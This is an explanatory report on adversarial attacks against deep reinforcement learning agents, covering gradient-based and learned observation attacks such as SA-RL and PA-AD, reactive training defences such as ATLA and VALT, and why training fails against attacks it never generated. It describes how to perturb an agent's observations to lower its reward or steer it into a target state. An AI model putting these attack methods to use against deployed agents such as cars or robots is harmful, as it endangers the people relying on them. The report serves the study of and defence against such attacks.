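# Reactive and proactive adversarial training for deep reinforcement learning, and attacks missing from training

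## What does an attack on a trained agent look like, and what do "reactive" and "proactive" mean?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns to increase its total reward. "Deep" refers to the neural network that turns the agent's observations into actions. Researchers use the method for video games, robot control and parts of driving.

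A change too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network image classifier mislabel a picture. Huang, Papernot and colleagues found in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) that agents controlled by neural networks have the same weakness. Small changes to the screen image sharply lowered their agents' scores in four Atari games, and this held for all three training algorithms they tested.

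One broad family of defences generates attacks during training so the agent learns to cope with them. Another builds resistance to a whole set of possible changes into the training objective. It is an open question whether the second family copes better with attacks that were not generated in training, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as an attack.

### The agent and its task

The usual model of driving a car on a motorway is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), a state includes the positions of cars and the colour of the traffic lights, and the actions include turning, accelerating and slowing down.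 The car earns a positive reward for getting closer to its destination and a negative one for a collision.

The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. It equals r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A car that tailgates at high speed may receive a high reward now and still be in a low-value state.

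Two training algorithms come up often, the deep Q-network (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A DQN estimates Q for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. It is "off-policy", meaning that it learns from stored experience, which older versions of the agent may have collected. It suits choices from a short list, such as which lane to take. PPO adjusts the policy directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and clips each update to keep the new policy close to the old one. It is "on-policy", meaning that it learns from what the current policy does, and it can handle continuous actions such as a steering angle.

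### An attacker between the world and the agent

An observation perturbation changes what the agent sees but not the true state of the environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that finds its position by GPS. If the reported position is slightly off, a route that would be safe from there can run the car into a wall. The policy chooses an action based on the reported position, but the environment computes the next state and reward from the real one.

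Their formal version, the state-adversarial MDP, adds an attacker to the ordinary MDP. The attacker takes the true state s and shows the agent an observation z. Without any limit the problem would become trivial, since the attacker could show anything at all. So z must come from the neighbourhood N(s), the set of observations an attacker may show in place of s. In nearly all experiments this is

N(s) = {z : ‖z − s‖∞ ≤ ε},

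which says that no coordinate of the observation may change by more than the budget ε. A coordinate might be the brightness of a pixel or the speed of a joint. The budget applies afresh at every time step. For Atari games Zhang and colleagues set ε to 1/255 of the brightness range, a single notch in an ordinary 8-bit image. For simulated robots, typical budgets run from 0.05 to 0.15 on rescaled sensor readings.

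*Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) describes the neighbourhood less formally. A speed-limit sign altered to show a different limit belongs in the neighbourhood because the agent may be unable to detect the change, but a stop sign in the same place does not, because it would be easy to detect. This description fits a car whose perception system passes on the limit as a number better than one that works from raw pixels, because turning one digit into another takes pixel changes far larger than 1/255. A change can therefore fit the informal description but fall outside the formula for N(s), and attacks outside N(s) are a separate problem.

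The agent then acts under partial observability. When it sees z, it can know only that the true state lies within ε of z, and several true states that call for different actions can produce the same observation. The standard model for this is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the state is hidden and the agent receives observations whose probabilities depend on that state. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that once the attacker's strategy is fixed, the agent's problem is exactly a POMDP. Good policies for POMDPs usually need memory, since earlier observations help to narrow down the true state.

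A small grid with a goal and some traps illustrates this. The agent stores its policy in an exact table, so there is no neural network to fool, and the attacker may only make the agent see a neighbouring cell in place of its own. Without an attack, the agent reaches the goal easily. Under the best attacker, it repeatedly walks into a trap. A policy with a little memory, computed for that same attacker, prevents almost all of the damage. Part of the weakness is therefore in the policy itself and would remain even with a perfect neural network.

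That remedy assumed a known attacker, however. An ordinary POMDP fixes the observation probabilities in advance, whereas a worst-case attacker chooses them in response to the policy. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues showed that, against such an attacker, there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state, and that acting partly at random can beat every deterministic policy. In the paper's three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an attack earns zero reward when the attacker always shows it the wrong state, while a policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns some reward.

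### How attacks differ

The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) classifies attacks by the component under attack (state, action, model or reward), while *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies them by the type of perturbation and its target. Five properties of an attack matter most for judging defences.

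The ∞-norm limit above allows a faint change to every coordinate. An ℓ1 limit caps the total change instead, so the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels. In the game Pong, Huang and colleagues found that the best attack of this sort adds a fake ball below the real one. Under the ∞-norm limit, ε = 0.001 was enough to cut the agent's return by half or more in many cases, although the altered image was identical to the original once stored in 8 bits. The ℓ1 attacks did the most damage for the same ε, but they were visible. The direction of a change matters far more than its size. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), Kos and Song found computed perturbations orders of magnitude more effective than random noise on Pong. The benchmark *RoAd-RL* (2026) also describes attacks that stay coherent from one time step to the next, which makes them harder to detect.

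Most attackers try to make the agent's return as low as possible. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label is wrong, but a wrong action at a harmless moment doesn't reduce an agent's return, so attacks on agents are measured by how much reward is lost. Other attackers try to bring the agent to a particular state, for instance by steering a car to a particular obstacle. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an "enchanting attack" of this type. A video model predicts future frames, a planner finds a series of actions that leads to the target, and the attacker perturbs each observation so that the agent takes the next action in the plan. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time.

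**Planning horizon.** A myopic attacker does the most harm it can at the current step by keeping the agent from its best action. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) points out that this can be a poor strategy, because an attacker that plans ahead may do less harm now in order to lead the agent into a trap later. On a road, a myopic attacker might cause needless braking, while one that plans might guide the car into a lane that is about to end.

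**Knowledge of the agent.** A white-box attacker knows the network and its weights, while a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Demontis and colleagues note that full knowledge is rarely realistic, but assuming it lets a tester look for the worst case. Keeping the network secret does not protect an agent well. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on one network and used them on another that played the same game. The attacks were weaker on the second network, and weaker still when it had been trained with a different algorithm, but they still lowered the return significantly in most games.

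Besides falsifying observations, an attacker may interfere with the agent's actions, for example through a faulty actuator, or with the dynamics of the world, by changing friction or pushing a robot. An attacker may also control another player. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their world, cites work that attacks an agent through its opponent. These attacks differ in kind from false observations. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues explains that an agent facing a fixed opponent still sees the true state and has an ordinary MDP to solve, whereas a fixed observation attacker leaves it with a POMDP, which is harder. Tampering with the rewards or data during training is a separate problem.

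An attack category is a group of attacks with similar perturbations, targets, planning horizons and attacker access. An unseen attack is one from a category absent from the agent's training. For example, if the agent trained only against attackers that don't plan ahead, an attack by one that does is unseen. Searching longer for the same kind of perturbation doesn't make an attack unseen. Without this distinction, a paper can report success against "new" attacks that closely resemble the old ones.

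### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest of these attacks. It takes a loss that grows as the policy moves away from its preferred action, computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the observation, and shifts each coordinate of the observation by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and moves the result back into the allowed neighbourhood whenever a step leaves it.

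The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches N(s) for the observation that makes the policy's action probabilities differ most from those for the true state. It doesn't use an estimate of value, so the new action may not be worse. The Robust Sarsa attack first estimates Q by running the fixed agent, with a penalty that keeps the estimate steady under small changes of action. It then searches for the observation that triggers the action with the lowest estimated value. Zhang and colleagues introduced both attacks in 2020 because earlier attacks relied on the value estimate left over from training and failed when that estimate was poor.

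A strategically timed attack is made only when the agent's choice of action matters most. Lin and colleagues compare the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions, and attack only when the gap exceeds a threshold. In Pong, the gap is large when the ball is near the paddle and small when it is far away. Across five Atari games, this method reduced the agents' reward as much as attacking at every step, with a quarter as many attacks.

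SA-RL trains the attacker by reinforcement learning. The attacker's action is the perturbation, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. A fixed agent and its environment together form an MDP for the attacker, so solving it perfectly would give the worst-case attack, though in practice a neural network only approximates that solution. The method is harder to use with images because the attacker must learn to output a whole image. PA-AD, from Sun and colleagues, splits the attack into two parts. A learned "director" chooses the direction in which to push the agent's action probabilities, and a gradient-based "actor" computes the observation that pushes them furthest that way. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director's task is far smaller than outputting an image.

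| Attack | Does it plan ahead? | What it needs from the agent | Training beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD | No | Gradients | None |
| MAD | No | Gradients | None |
| Robust Sarsa | Only through a value estimate | Gradients and trial runs | A value estimate |
| Strategically timed | It chooses when to strike, without planning a route | Action probabilities and gradients | None |
| SA-RL | Yes | Trial runs only | A full attacker |
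| PA-AD | Yes | Gradients and trial runs | A full attacker |

Whether an agent looks safe can depend on which attack is used to test it. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested attacks with a budget of 0.15 on an ordinary PPO agent controlling Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The agent's nominal return, its total reward when nobody attacks, was 5687. Its return fell to 5261 under random noise, 1759 under MAD, 268 under Robust Sarsa and −872 under SA-RL, which made the robot move backwards. The last two attacks had an advantage because each was run with several settings and only the strongest result was reported. Even so, SA-RL was the strongest attack in all four environments tested.

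### Where "reactive" and "proactive" come from

In computer security, "reactive" and "proactive" described defenders before deep reinforcement learning research used them to describe attacks. A reactive defender waits for an attack and then designs a countermeasure, so it cannot prevent an attack never seen before. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) gives the example of spam. Around 2005 spammers moved their text into images, defenders built filters that could read text in images, and spammers then blurred the text with noise. A proactive defender instead models likely attackers, simulates their attacks and prepares countermeasures before the system goes into use. By this definition, training an agent on simulated attacks is a proactive defence.

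"Reactive" was not always a criticism. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, proved in a game-theoretic model that a reactive defender can compete with the best fixed proactive defence, provided the defender learns from all past attacks and does not overreact to the latest one.

Research on image classifiers adopted both terms, mostly using "proactive" for defences applied before training ends and "reactive" for those applied afterwards. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) and *A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2019) both class adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs, as proactive. Demontis and colleagues do the same for driving. Their proactive group also includes regularisation, which penalises a policy for being sensitive to its input. They reserve "reactive" for detecting attacked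 inputs and cleaning them up, and they put combinations of the two in a hybrid class. Under their scheme, both of the families compared here are proactive.

One exception comes closer to the newer usage. In *Deep Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2020), Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues define "proactive" as strengthening a network before anyone attacks it, but still label adversarial training reactive. Their experiment suggests why. Retraining a classifier of breast cancer images on a batch of attacks corrected 92% of that batch, but they could easily generate new attacks against the retrained model, which they call an endless circle.

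Belaire and colleagues brought that sense of the word to reinforcement learning. In the abstract of their 2023 version, they call a method reactive if it improves against adversarial examples generated at each iteration, and offer a "more proactive" alternative that optimises regret, roughly the reward lost by acting on a false observation. In the version published in 2024, they still contrast reactive methods, which respond to known adversaries, with "adversary-agnostic" ones, which never interact with an attacked environment during training. Both kinds of defence are built before deployment, so the distinction is now whether the agent's training depends on particular attackers, and no longer when the defence takes place.

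In this report, *reactive training* means training on attacks generated against the agent as it learns. Some papers use the terms "attack-driven" or "adversarial retraining" for this. A *proactive objective* is a training objective that accounts for every perturbation in a stated set without the agent having to train in an attacked environment.

The 2020 regularisation method of Zhang and colleagues searches, at each state the agent visits, for the observation in N(s) that would change the policy most, and penalises that change. The search closely resembles a MAD attack, but the method counts as proactive here because the agent never has to act on the false observation while it gathers experience. Methods that use regret can be either proactive or reactive. Belaire and colleagues also have a version that generates adversarial policies and trains a response to them, which makes it reactive.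 A proactive objective covers only the perturbations in its stated set, which in most of this work is N(s) at one chosen budget.

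## How does reactive adversarial training work?

Reactive training puts an attacker inside the training loop. At each time step, the attacker uses the agent's current policy to compute an observation z in N(s) that should mislead the agent, and the agent acts on z. After a batch of steps, the training algorithm updates the policy to make actions that turned out well more likely. The old perturbations may no longer work on the updated policy, so the attacker computes new ones and the loop repeats.

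The learning algorithm has to record the false observation z that the agent saw, not the true state. Agents trained on the true states did worse in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 experiments. Such an agent learns how to act when it knows the true state, which it doesn't know under attack.

### Gradient attacks in the replay memory

The earliest versions adapted a defence from image classification. In 2017 Kos and Song, and separately Behzadan and Munir, computed gradient-based perturbations of the game screen and added the attacked frames to the replay memory, the stored experience from which a DQN learns. The gains were modest. According to the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, Behzadan and Munir raised an attacked agent's Pong score from −21, the lowest possible, to −5, where a perfect score is +21.

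Zhang and colleagues then tested this "naive" adversarial training more widely and found that DQN agents lost some of their ordinary performance without gaining protection. They attacked half the training frames with a budget of 1/255 and evaluated the agents with a ten-step PGD attack. In Pong, the nominal return fell from 21 to about 10, and the return under attack stayed at −21. In BankHeist, another Atari game, the nominal return fell from 1308 to 1126, and the return under attack fell from 56 to 9.

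The results for PPO were far worse. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the nominal return was 3168 for an ordinary agent, 174 for an agent attacked on half its training steps, and 6 for one attacked on every step. Under the strongest attack (budget 0.075), the ordinary agent still earned 733, more than either adversarially trained agent earned without an attack. Zhang and colleagues also tried deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. Adversarial training did less damage there, but any benefit was also small. In Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the return under attack rose from 790 to 837 when half the training steps were attacked and fell to 302 when all of them were.

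Part of the problem was that the training attacks were weak. They followed the gradient of a value estimate, and PPO learns only V, the value of being in a state, not Q, the value of an action. The attacker therefore searched for the observation z with the lowest V(z). But an observation does damage by triggering a bad action in the true state, whether or not V(z) is low. For example, a position right beside a wall has a low value, but a car that wrongly observes itself there may just steer away from the wall, which does no harm on a wide road.

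Weak attacks explain why the agents gained no protection, but not why their nominal return collapsed. The collapse may be largely due to details of the training. In the 2021 paper, a PPO agent trained on critic-based attacks (guided by a learned value estimate) kept a nominal return of 2755 in Hopper at the same budget. But its return under the strongest attack was 291, still below the ordinary agent's 636.

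### ATLA: training the attacker too

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the gradient attack with SA-RL, the learned attacker whose reward is the agent's with the sign reversed. To this attacker, an agent with a fixed policy π is simply part of the environment. If the true state is s and the attacker shows z, the next state s′ follows with probability

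p̂(s′ | s, z) = Σₐ π(a | z) p(s′ | s, a).

The observation z determines the probability that the agent takes each action a, and the action determines the probability that the environment moves to s′. A large penalty for any z outside N(s) keeps the attacker within its budget. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the attacker. In practice, the attacker's network outputs a change to each coordinate, and the program clips each change to between −ε and ε.

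Training then alternates:

1. Hold the attacker fixed. The agent collects a batch of experience under attack, and PPO updates the agent.
2. Hold the agent fixed. The attacker collects its own batch, and PPO updates the attacker.
3. Repeat.

The aim is a maximin policy, one whose worst outcome is as good as possible. However, the theory covers updates to the agent or the attacker only while the other is held fixed, and in the experiments each got a single update per turn. The attacker is therefore always somewhat out of date and never the worst one possible.

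While the attacker is fixed, the agent faces a POMDP, where memory helps, so Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from earlier observations. A third version added a smoothness penalty, like the one in their 2020 paper, to discourage the policy from changing much within N(s). The table gives each agent's return under the most damaging of six kinds of attack. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional, two-legged runner.

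| Training | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) | HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) | Ant (ε = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 636 | 1086 | −660 | −872 |
| Critic-based attacks | 291 | 733 | 447 | −672 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2213 | 2170 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 1224 | 3219 | 2485 | 716 |
| Smoothness penalty only | 1076 | 2908 | 3028 | 2511 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 1772 | 3239 | 4806 | 3765 |

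ATLA outperformed ordinary PPO in all four environments, and adding memory improved it further. Memory without adversarial training was not enough, as an ordinary PPO agent with an LSTM fell to −513 in Ant and −886 in HalfCheetah under attack. In an evaluation that was demanding for its time, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 new SA-RL attackers with different settings against each finished agent and reported the lowest return, so the results can't be explained by agents getting used to one opponent.

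The last two rows matter for comparing reactive and proactive defences because the smoothness penalty is a proactive objective. By itself, the penalty beat plain ATLA in every environment, and the best agents combined it with ATLA. Later papers often use this combination as their "ATLA" baseline, so that baseline's results cannot all be credited to reactive training.

### PA-ATLA: choosing an action to induce

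ATLA without the penalty did worst in Ant, and the size of the observation is a likely reason. At every step, the SA-RL attacker must choose a change to each of the observation's 111 coordinates, while the agent chooses an action with only 8 coordinates.

Sun and colleagues took advantage of this by putting their PA-AD attacker into the same alternating loop, a method they call PA-ATLA. For continuous actions, the director picks a harmful target action â. The actor then searches N(s) by gradient steps for the observation that brings the agent's action closest to it:

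z = argmin ‖π(z) − â‖, with z in N(s).

The director's reward is the negative of the agent's, so it learns which target actions lower the agent's later rewards. In Ant, it chooses 8 numbers per step, while SA-RL chooses 111.

In principle, the attacker can still find an optimal attack with the smaller search. Sun and colleagues proved that some optimal attack always pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in some direction, so the attacker needs to learn only the direction. It also starts out stronger, because the actor pushes hard from the first step. An untrained PA-AD attacker behaves much like the MAD attack, whereas an untrained SA-RL attacker behaves much like random noise. PA-AD needs the agent's gradients, but whoever is training the agent already has them.

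Sun and colleagues compared PA-ATLA with the combined version of ATLA (memory and penalty), using the same budgets as before:

| Environment | PA-ATLA, no attack | PA-ATLA under SA-RL | PA-ATLA under PA-AD | ATLA under SA-RL | ATLA under PA-AD | Ordinary PPO under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3449 | 1529 | 2521 | 1772 | 1232 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4178 | 3450 | 2248 | 3663 | 1224 | 804 |
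| HalfCheetah | 6289 | 4872 | 3840 | 5058 | 2576 | −356 |
| Ant | 5469 | 3694 | 2986 | 3765 | 220 | −2580 |

Reactive training clearly works against the kind of attack it generates. Under PA-AD, the PA-ATLA agents kept between 54% and 73% of their nominal return, while the ordinary agent in Ant ran backwards. The loss in nominal return was small. PA-ATLA agents earned somewhat more than ordinary PPO agents in Hopper and 4% to 12% less in the other three environments. Sun and colleagues also report better robustness in Atari games at attack budgets of up to 3/255.

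Each agent also did better than the other against the attacker it had trained with. The ATLA agents were slightly ahead under SA-RL in all four environments but well behind under PA-AD. In Ant, their score fell from 3765 under SA-RL to 220 under PA-AD. Both attackers have the same budget and plan ahead, but PA-AD found damaging observations that the SA-RL attackers had missed. This suggests that adversarial training may not protect an agent from attacks that training did not generate.

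### What the second learner costs

Zhang and colleagues trained ATLA agents for 5 million steps in Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO. In Ant, they trained both for 10 million. These figures understate the total number of training steps if the attacker gathers separate experience. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) lists 10 million steps for ATLA and PA-ATLA in the three smaller environments and 20 million in Ant, twice its figures for ordinary PPO. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) likewise estimates that training the attacker roughly doubles the computation. The attacker also has its own learning rates and exploration settings to tune.

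Progress during training can be erratic. Zhang and colleagues report that ATLA reliably converged in all their environments, but in their Hopper checkpoints the nominal return was 3440 a fifth of the way through training, 1161 at two fifths and 3013 at three fifths. The return under the Robust Sarsa attack reached 3181 at four fifths, then fell to 2244 by the end. Results also varied so much between runs that the researchers trained 21 agents for every setting and reported the one with median robustness.

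The attacker and the agent are hard to keep in balance because each learns against the other. If the attacker improves too quickly, the agent fails almost every time, and if it improves too slowly, the agent only learns to beat a weak opponent. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest this is why their direct version of alternating training did poorly. They paired a PPO attacker with an agent trained by soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that handles continuous actions and rewards the agent for keeping them somewhat random. In Ant, training the pair took 13 million steps, and the agent's worst return under attack was still −354.

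### VALT: an attacker derived from the agent's own values

Off-policy algorithms such as SAC need much less experience than PPO because they reuse old data. But they are poorly suited to ATLA, because its attacker learns from the behaviour of a fixed agent and an off-policy agent changes constantly. Nakanishi and colleagues' virtual alternating training (VALT) avoids this problem by not training the attacker through reinforcement learning.

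It uses a symmetry. The attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, so for a fixed agent the attacker's value function is also the agent's value function with the sign reversed. An agent that estimates its own value under the worst attack already has what the attacker needs. Let V(s, z) be the return the agent can expect if it is really in state s but acts on the observation z, with attacks continuing afterwards. The attacker then shows each z in N(s) with probability proportional to

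exp(−V(s, z) / τ).

The attacker is more likely to pick observations that would harm the agent more. The temperature τ controls how strongly it favors them. Near zero, it almost always picks the worst observation, and at high values it picks almost at random. This softer attacker is also meant to make training steadier, because the agent is not always reacting to a single worst case that may change abruptly between updates.

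One version, VALT-SOFT, trains a small network to imitate this distribution. Another, VALT-EPS, mixes the worst observation, which it finds by gradient search, with random ones from N(s). Neither needs extra steps in the environment. Both count as reactive here, since they compute attacks against the current policy and the agent gathers some of its experience with perturbed observations. Training is sensitive to how much of the experience is perturbed. It worked in HalfCheetah with all of the experience perturbed, but in Ant that made VALT-SOFT so pessimistic that training broke down. An even mix of clean and perturbed experience generally worked.

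Nakanishi and colleagues tested every agent with eight attacks, including versions of SA-RL and PA-AD, and kept the lowest average return. They used the same budgets as the earlier papers.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | −51 | 2979 | 337 | −1953 |
| SAC with smoothness penalty | 2026 | 2947 | 5180 | 68 |
| SAC agent, PPO attacker | 1823 | 3198 | 1343 | −354 |
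| VALT-EPS | 4647 | 3212 | 3442 | 1487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 3584 | 2986 | 4981 | 2757 |
| PPO with smoothness penalty | 2839 | 1528 | 281 | 3196 |
| ATLA | 3504 | 1806 | 2359 | 2408 |
| PA-ATLA | 3235 | 1020 | 1625 | 2700 |

VALT needed between 0.5 and 3 million steps, about a seventh to a twentieth of what ATLA used. At least one of its two versions beat ATLA and PA-ATLA in every environment, though in Ant the lead over PA-ATLA was only 57 points. Its clearest success was in HalfCheetah. The Hopper result means little, because ordinary SAC with no defence scored nearly as well. In Walker2d and Ant, an agent with only the smoothness penalty had the best worst-case return, using SAC in one and PPO in the other. VALT itself used that penalty everywhere except Walker2d, so these results don't show that generating attacks is better than penalising sensitivity.

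PA-ATLA did worse than ATLA in three of the four environments here, but in Sun and colleagues' comparison it had the higher average return across attacks in all four. The ranking of two similar defences can evidently change with the implementation and the set of attacks.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

An attack can be too strong for the agent to learn from, because if every action ends in failure, all actions look equally bad. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. In open country, the agent can recover from an attack that corrupts nearly everything it sees, but on the bridge the same attack makes crossing practically impossible, however long the agent trains. If another route is nearly as good, training with strong attacks near the bridge helps the agent learn to take that route,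 but if the bridge is the only way across, attacks there have to be weak enough that the agent can still cross.

One fixed budget for every state cannot do both, so Schott and colleagues let the strength depend on the state. They define an attack as α-reward-preserving, for α between 0 and 1, if a policy adapted to the attack could still achieve

Q_attacked ≥ Q_worst + α (Q_nominal − Q_worst).

Q_nominal is the best achievable return with no attack, and Q_worst is the best achievable return under the worst attack in the permitted set. If these are 100 and 20, and α = 0.6, the attacker may use only attacks under which the agent can still achieve a return of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. At α = 0 the attacker may use any permitted attack, and at α = 1 it may use only those that don't lower the best achievable return.

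α also affects how cautious the agent becomes. Roughly, the agent should switch to a safer action when the gain in its worst-case return exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in its nominal return. At α = 0.6 that factor is 1.5, so a detour that loses 10 points in normal conditions is worthwhile if it gains more than 15 in the worst case. The agent learns this caution only if the permitted attacks are sensibly limited. If the worst attack can destroy all reward everywhere, no route is safer than any other, and the agent learns to cope with misleading observations but not to avoid dangerous places.

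The best achievable returns can't be computed exactly for a neural network agent, so the training method estimates them. It splits each attack into a direction and a size. A gradient method supplies the direction, much as in FGSM. A separate network predicts the return for each possible size, using a slowly updated copy of the agent in place of the ideal policy. The program tries 40 sizes and finds the largest that still meets the target. It then draws the actual size at random, mostly below that limit, so that the network also trains on other sizes. Because the method relies on these estimates, the guarantee in the definition holds only approximately. The method also adds networks to a kind of training that already needed a lot of computation.

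Schott and colleagues tested the idea only on observation attacks in HalfCheetah, with three runs per setting. They started from a SAC agent that had learned to run without attacks and trained it for 30 million more steps. They limited the overall length of the perturbation (its ℓ2 norm) rather than each coordinate, so their numbers are not comparable with those above. Values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. The agent trained at 0.6 had higher returns at every attack strength tested, and a higher nominal return, than agents trained with a fixed strength or with strengths drawn uniformly at random.

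Each agent trained at a fixed attack strength coped well with attacks of that strength but much less well with considerably stronger or weaker ones, even though the method of attack was the same. Training at random strengths gave broader protection, but the agent trained with α = 0.6 did better at every strength.

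## Why does it fail on attacks that were never generated?

Reactive training reduces the damage done by the attackers it generates, but its objective has no term for any others. After training, an agent may meet any attacker that stays within the budget, and perhaps some that exceed it.

### What training leaves unbounded

Let L(π, μ) be the return that policy π loses to attacker μ, that is, the nominal return minus the attacked return. Let M be the set of all attackers that pick every false observation from N(s), and let G be the attackers generated in training. At its best, reactive training finds a policy that keeps this quantity small:

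W(G) = max L(π, μ), with μ in G.

The agent's safety after training depends on a different one:

W(M) = max L(π, μ), with μ in M.

G is part of M, so W(M) is at least as large as W(G), and nothing in the objective limits the difference. The problem is a little worse in practice because most training algorithms reduce the average loss over the generated attacks rather than the largest loss.

The gap closes if G includes the worst attacker for the finished policy. But the worst attacker changes as the policy changes during training. Between one million and five million steps, a devastating attack may become harmless and a useless one may become the most damaging. Training can also limit the gap without generating the worst attacker. If the policy's actions barely change anywhere in N(s), no attacker in M can do much harm, whether or not training generated it. The smoothness penalty works this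 way, which may be why the best ATLA agents used one.

Real attackers need not belong to M at all. Let F be the set of attackers that are feasible where the agent is used, and suppose that F contains M. The total shortfall then has two parts:

W(F) − W(G) = [W(F) − W(M)] + [W(M) − W(G)].

The first bracket is the loss from defining the set of attackers too narrowly, and the second is the loss from searching that set incompletely. A better search during training can reduce only the second.

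A larger budget adds to the first bracket, while an unseen category of attack can add to either. For an agent trained only on myopic attacks, an attacker that plans ahead is a new category inside M, while one that tilts the camera is probably outside M.

Budgets also have a natural order. An attacker with a budget of 0.15 can do everything that one with 0.075 can do, so the worst loss never falls as the budget grows, and a tester can plot how performance declines. Attack categories, such as falsifying sensor readings and hiding a teammate, have no such order. If an experiment changes the budget and the category together, a tester cannot tell which of the two caused a failure.

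### A car, three lanes and one missing attack

A constructed example with a single decision shows how training can succeed against one attack and leave the worst case as bad as before. A car is in the left-hand lane of three, there is an obstacle in one of the lanes, and the sensor reports "middle". An attacker can shift the report by one lane, so the obstacle may really be on the left, in the middle or on the right. The car's reward depends on what it does and where the obstacle is:

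| Action | Obstacle left | Obstacle middle | Obstacle right | Average in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Swerve | 8 | 9 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Slow | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car can keep driving fast unless the obstacle is in its own lane. Swerving takes it into the right-hand lane, where it crashes if the obstacle is there.

An undefended agent learns only from true reports, so it treats "middle" as always meaning middle, drives fast and earns 10. Suppose training also includes an attacker who shows "middle" when the obstacle is on the left, and that clean and attacked cases are equally common. Driving fast now averages (10 + 0)/2 = 5 and swerving averages (9 + 8)/2 = 8.5, so the agent learns to swerve. The defence works against this attack, since the agent earns 8 instead of 0 when attacked and loses only one point when nobody attacks.

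Then a different attacker shows the agent "middle" when the obstacle is on the right. The trained agent swerves and earns 0, while the undefended agent drives fast and earns 10. Training reduced the loss under the generated attack to 1 point (reward falls from 9 to 8), but the loss under the missing attack is 9 points, so the gap is 8. Each agent still earns 0 under its own worst attack, so training moved the weak point from one side of the road to the other.

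Driving slowly would have earned at least 6 in every case, but it averages two points less than swerving on the cases that occurred in training. The "right" case never came up in training, so the rewards in that column had no effect on the choice.

The numbers are chosen to produce this result. If swerving earned 7 with an obstacle on the right, training on one attack would protect the car against both. The example shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is.

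### How the gap opens

The simplest cause is a weak attacker. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning may not converge to the best attack, so the agent's return under that attacker can overstate its robustness. During training, it is hard to tell whether a high return under attack means that the agent is robust or that the attacker is weak.

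Poor attackers are not rare. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD attackers for the same number of steps against ordinary DQN agents in Atari games. In Pong, with a perturbation budget of only 0.0002, the agent still scored 20 out of 21 under SA-RL, one point less than under random noise. Under PA-AD it scored −21, the lowest possible. In RoadRunner, the agent kept 43,615 of its 46,278 points under SA-RL and none under PA-AD. An agent trained against those SA-RL attackers would have faced almost no effective attacks during training.

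An attacker can also be strong against one agent and weak against another. Andam and colleagues trained six agents with different defenses and attacked each with 432 versions of PA-AD that differed only in their training settings. They found little overlap between the agents when they compared the strongest 5% of settings against each one. The agent changes throughout reactive training, so settings that produce a strong attacker at the start may produce a weak one later.

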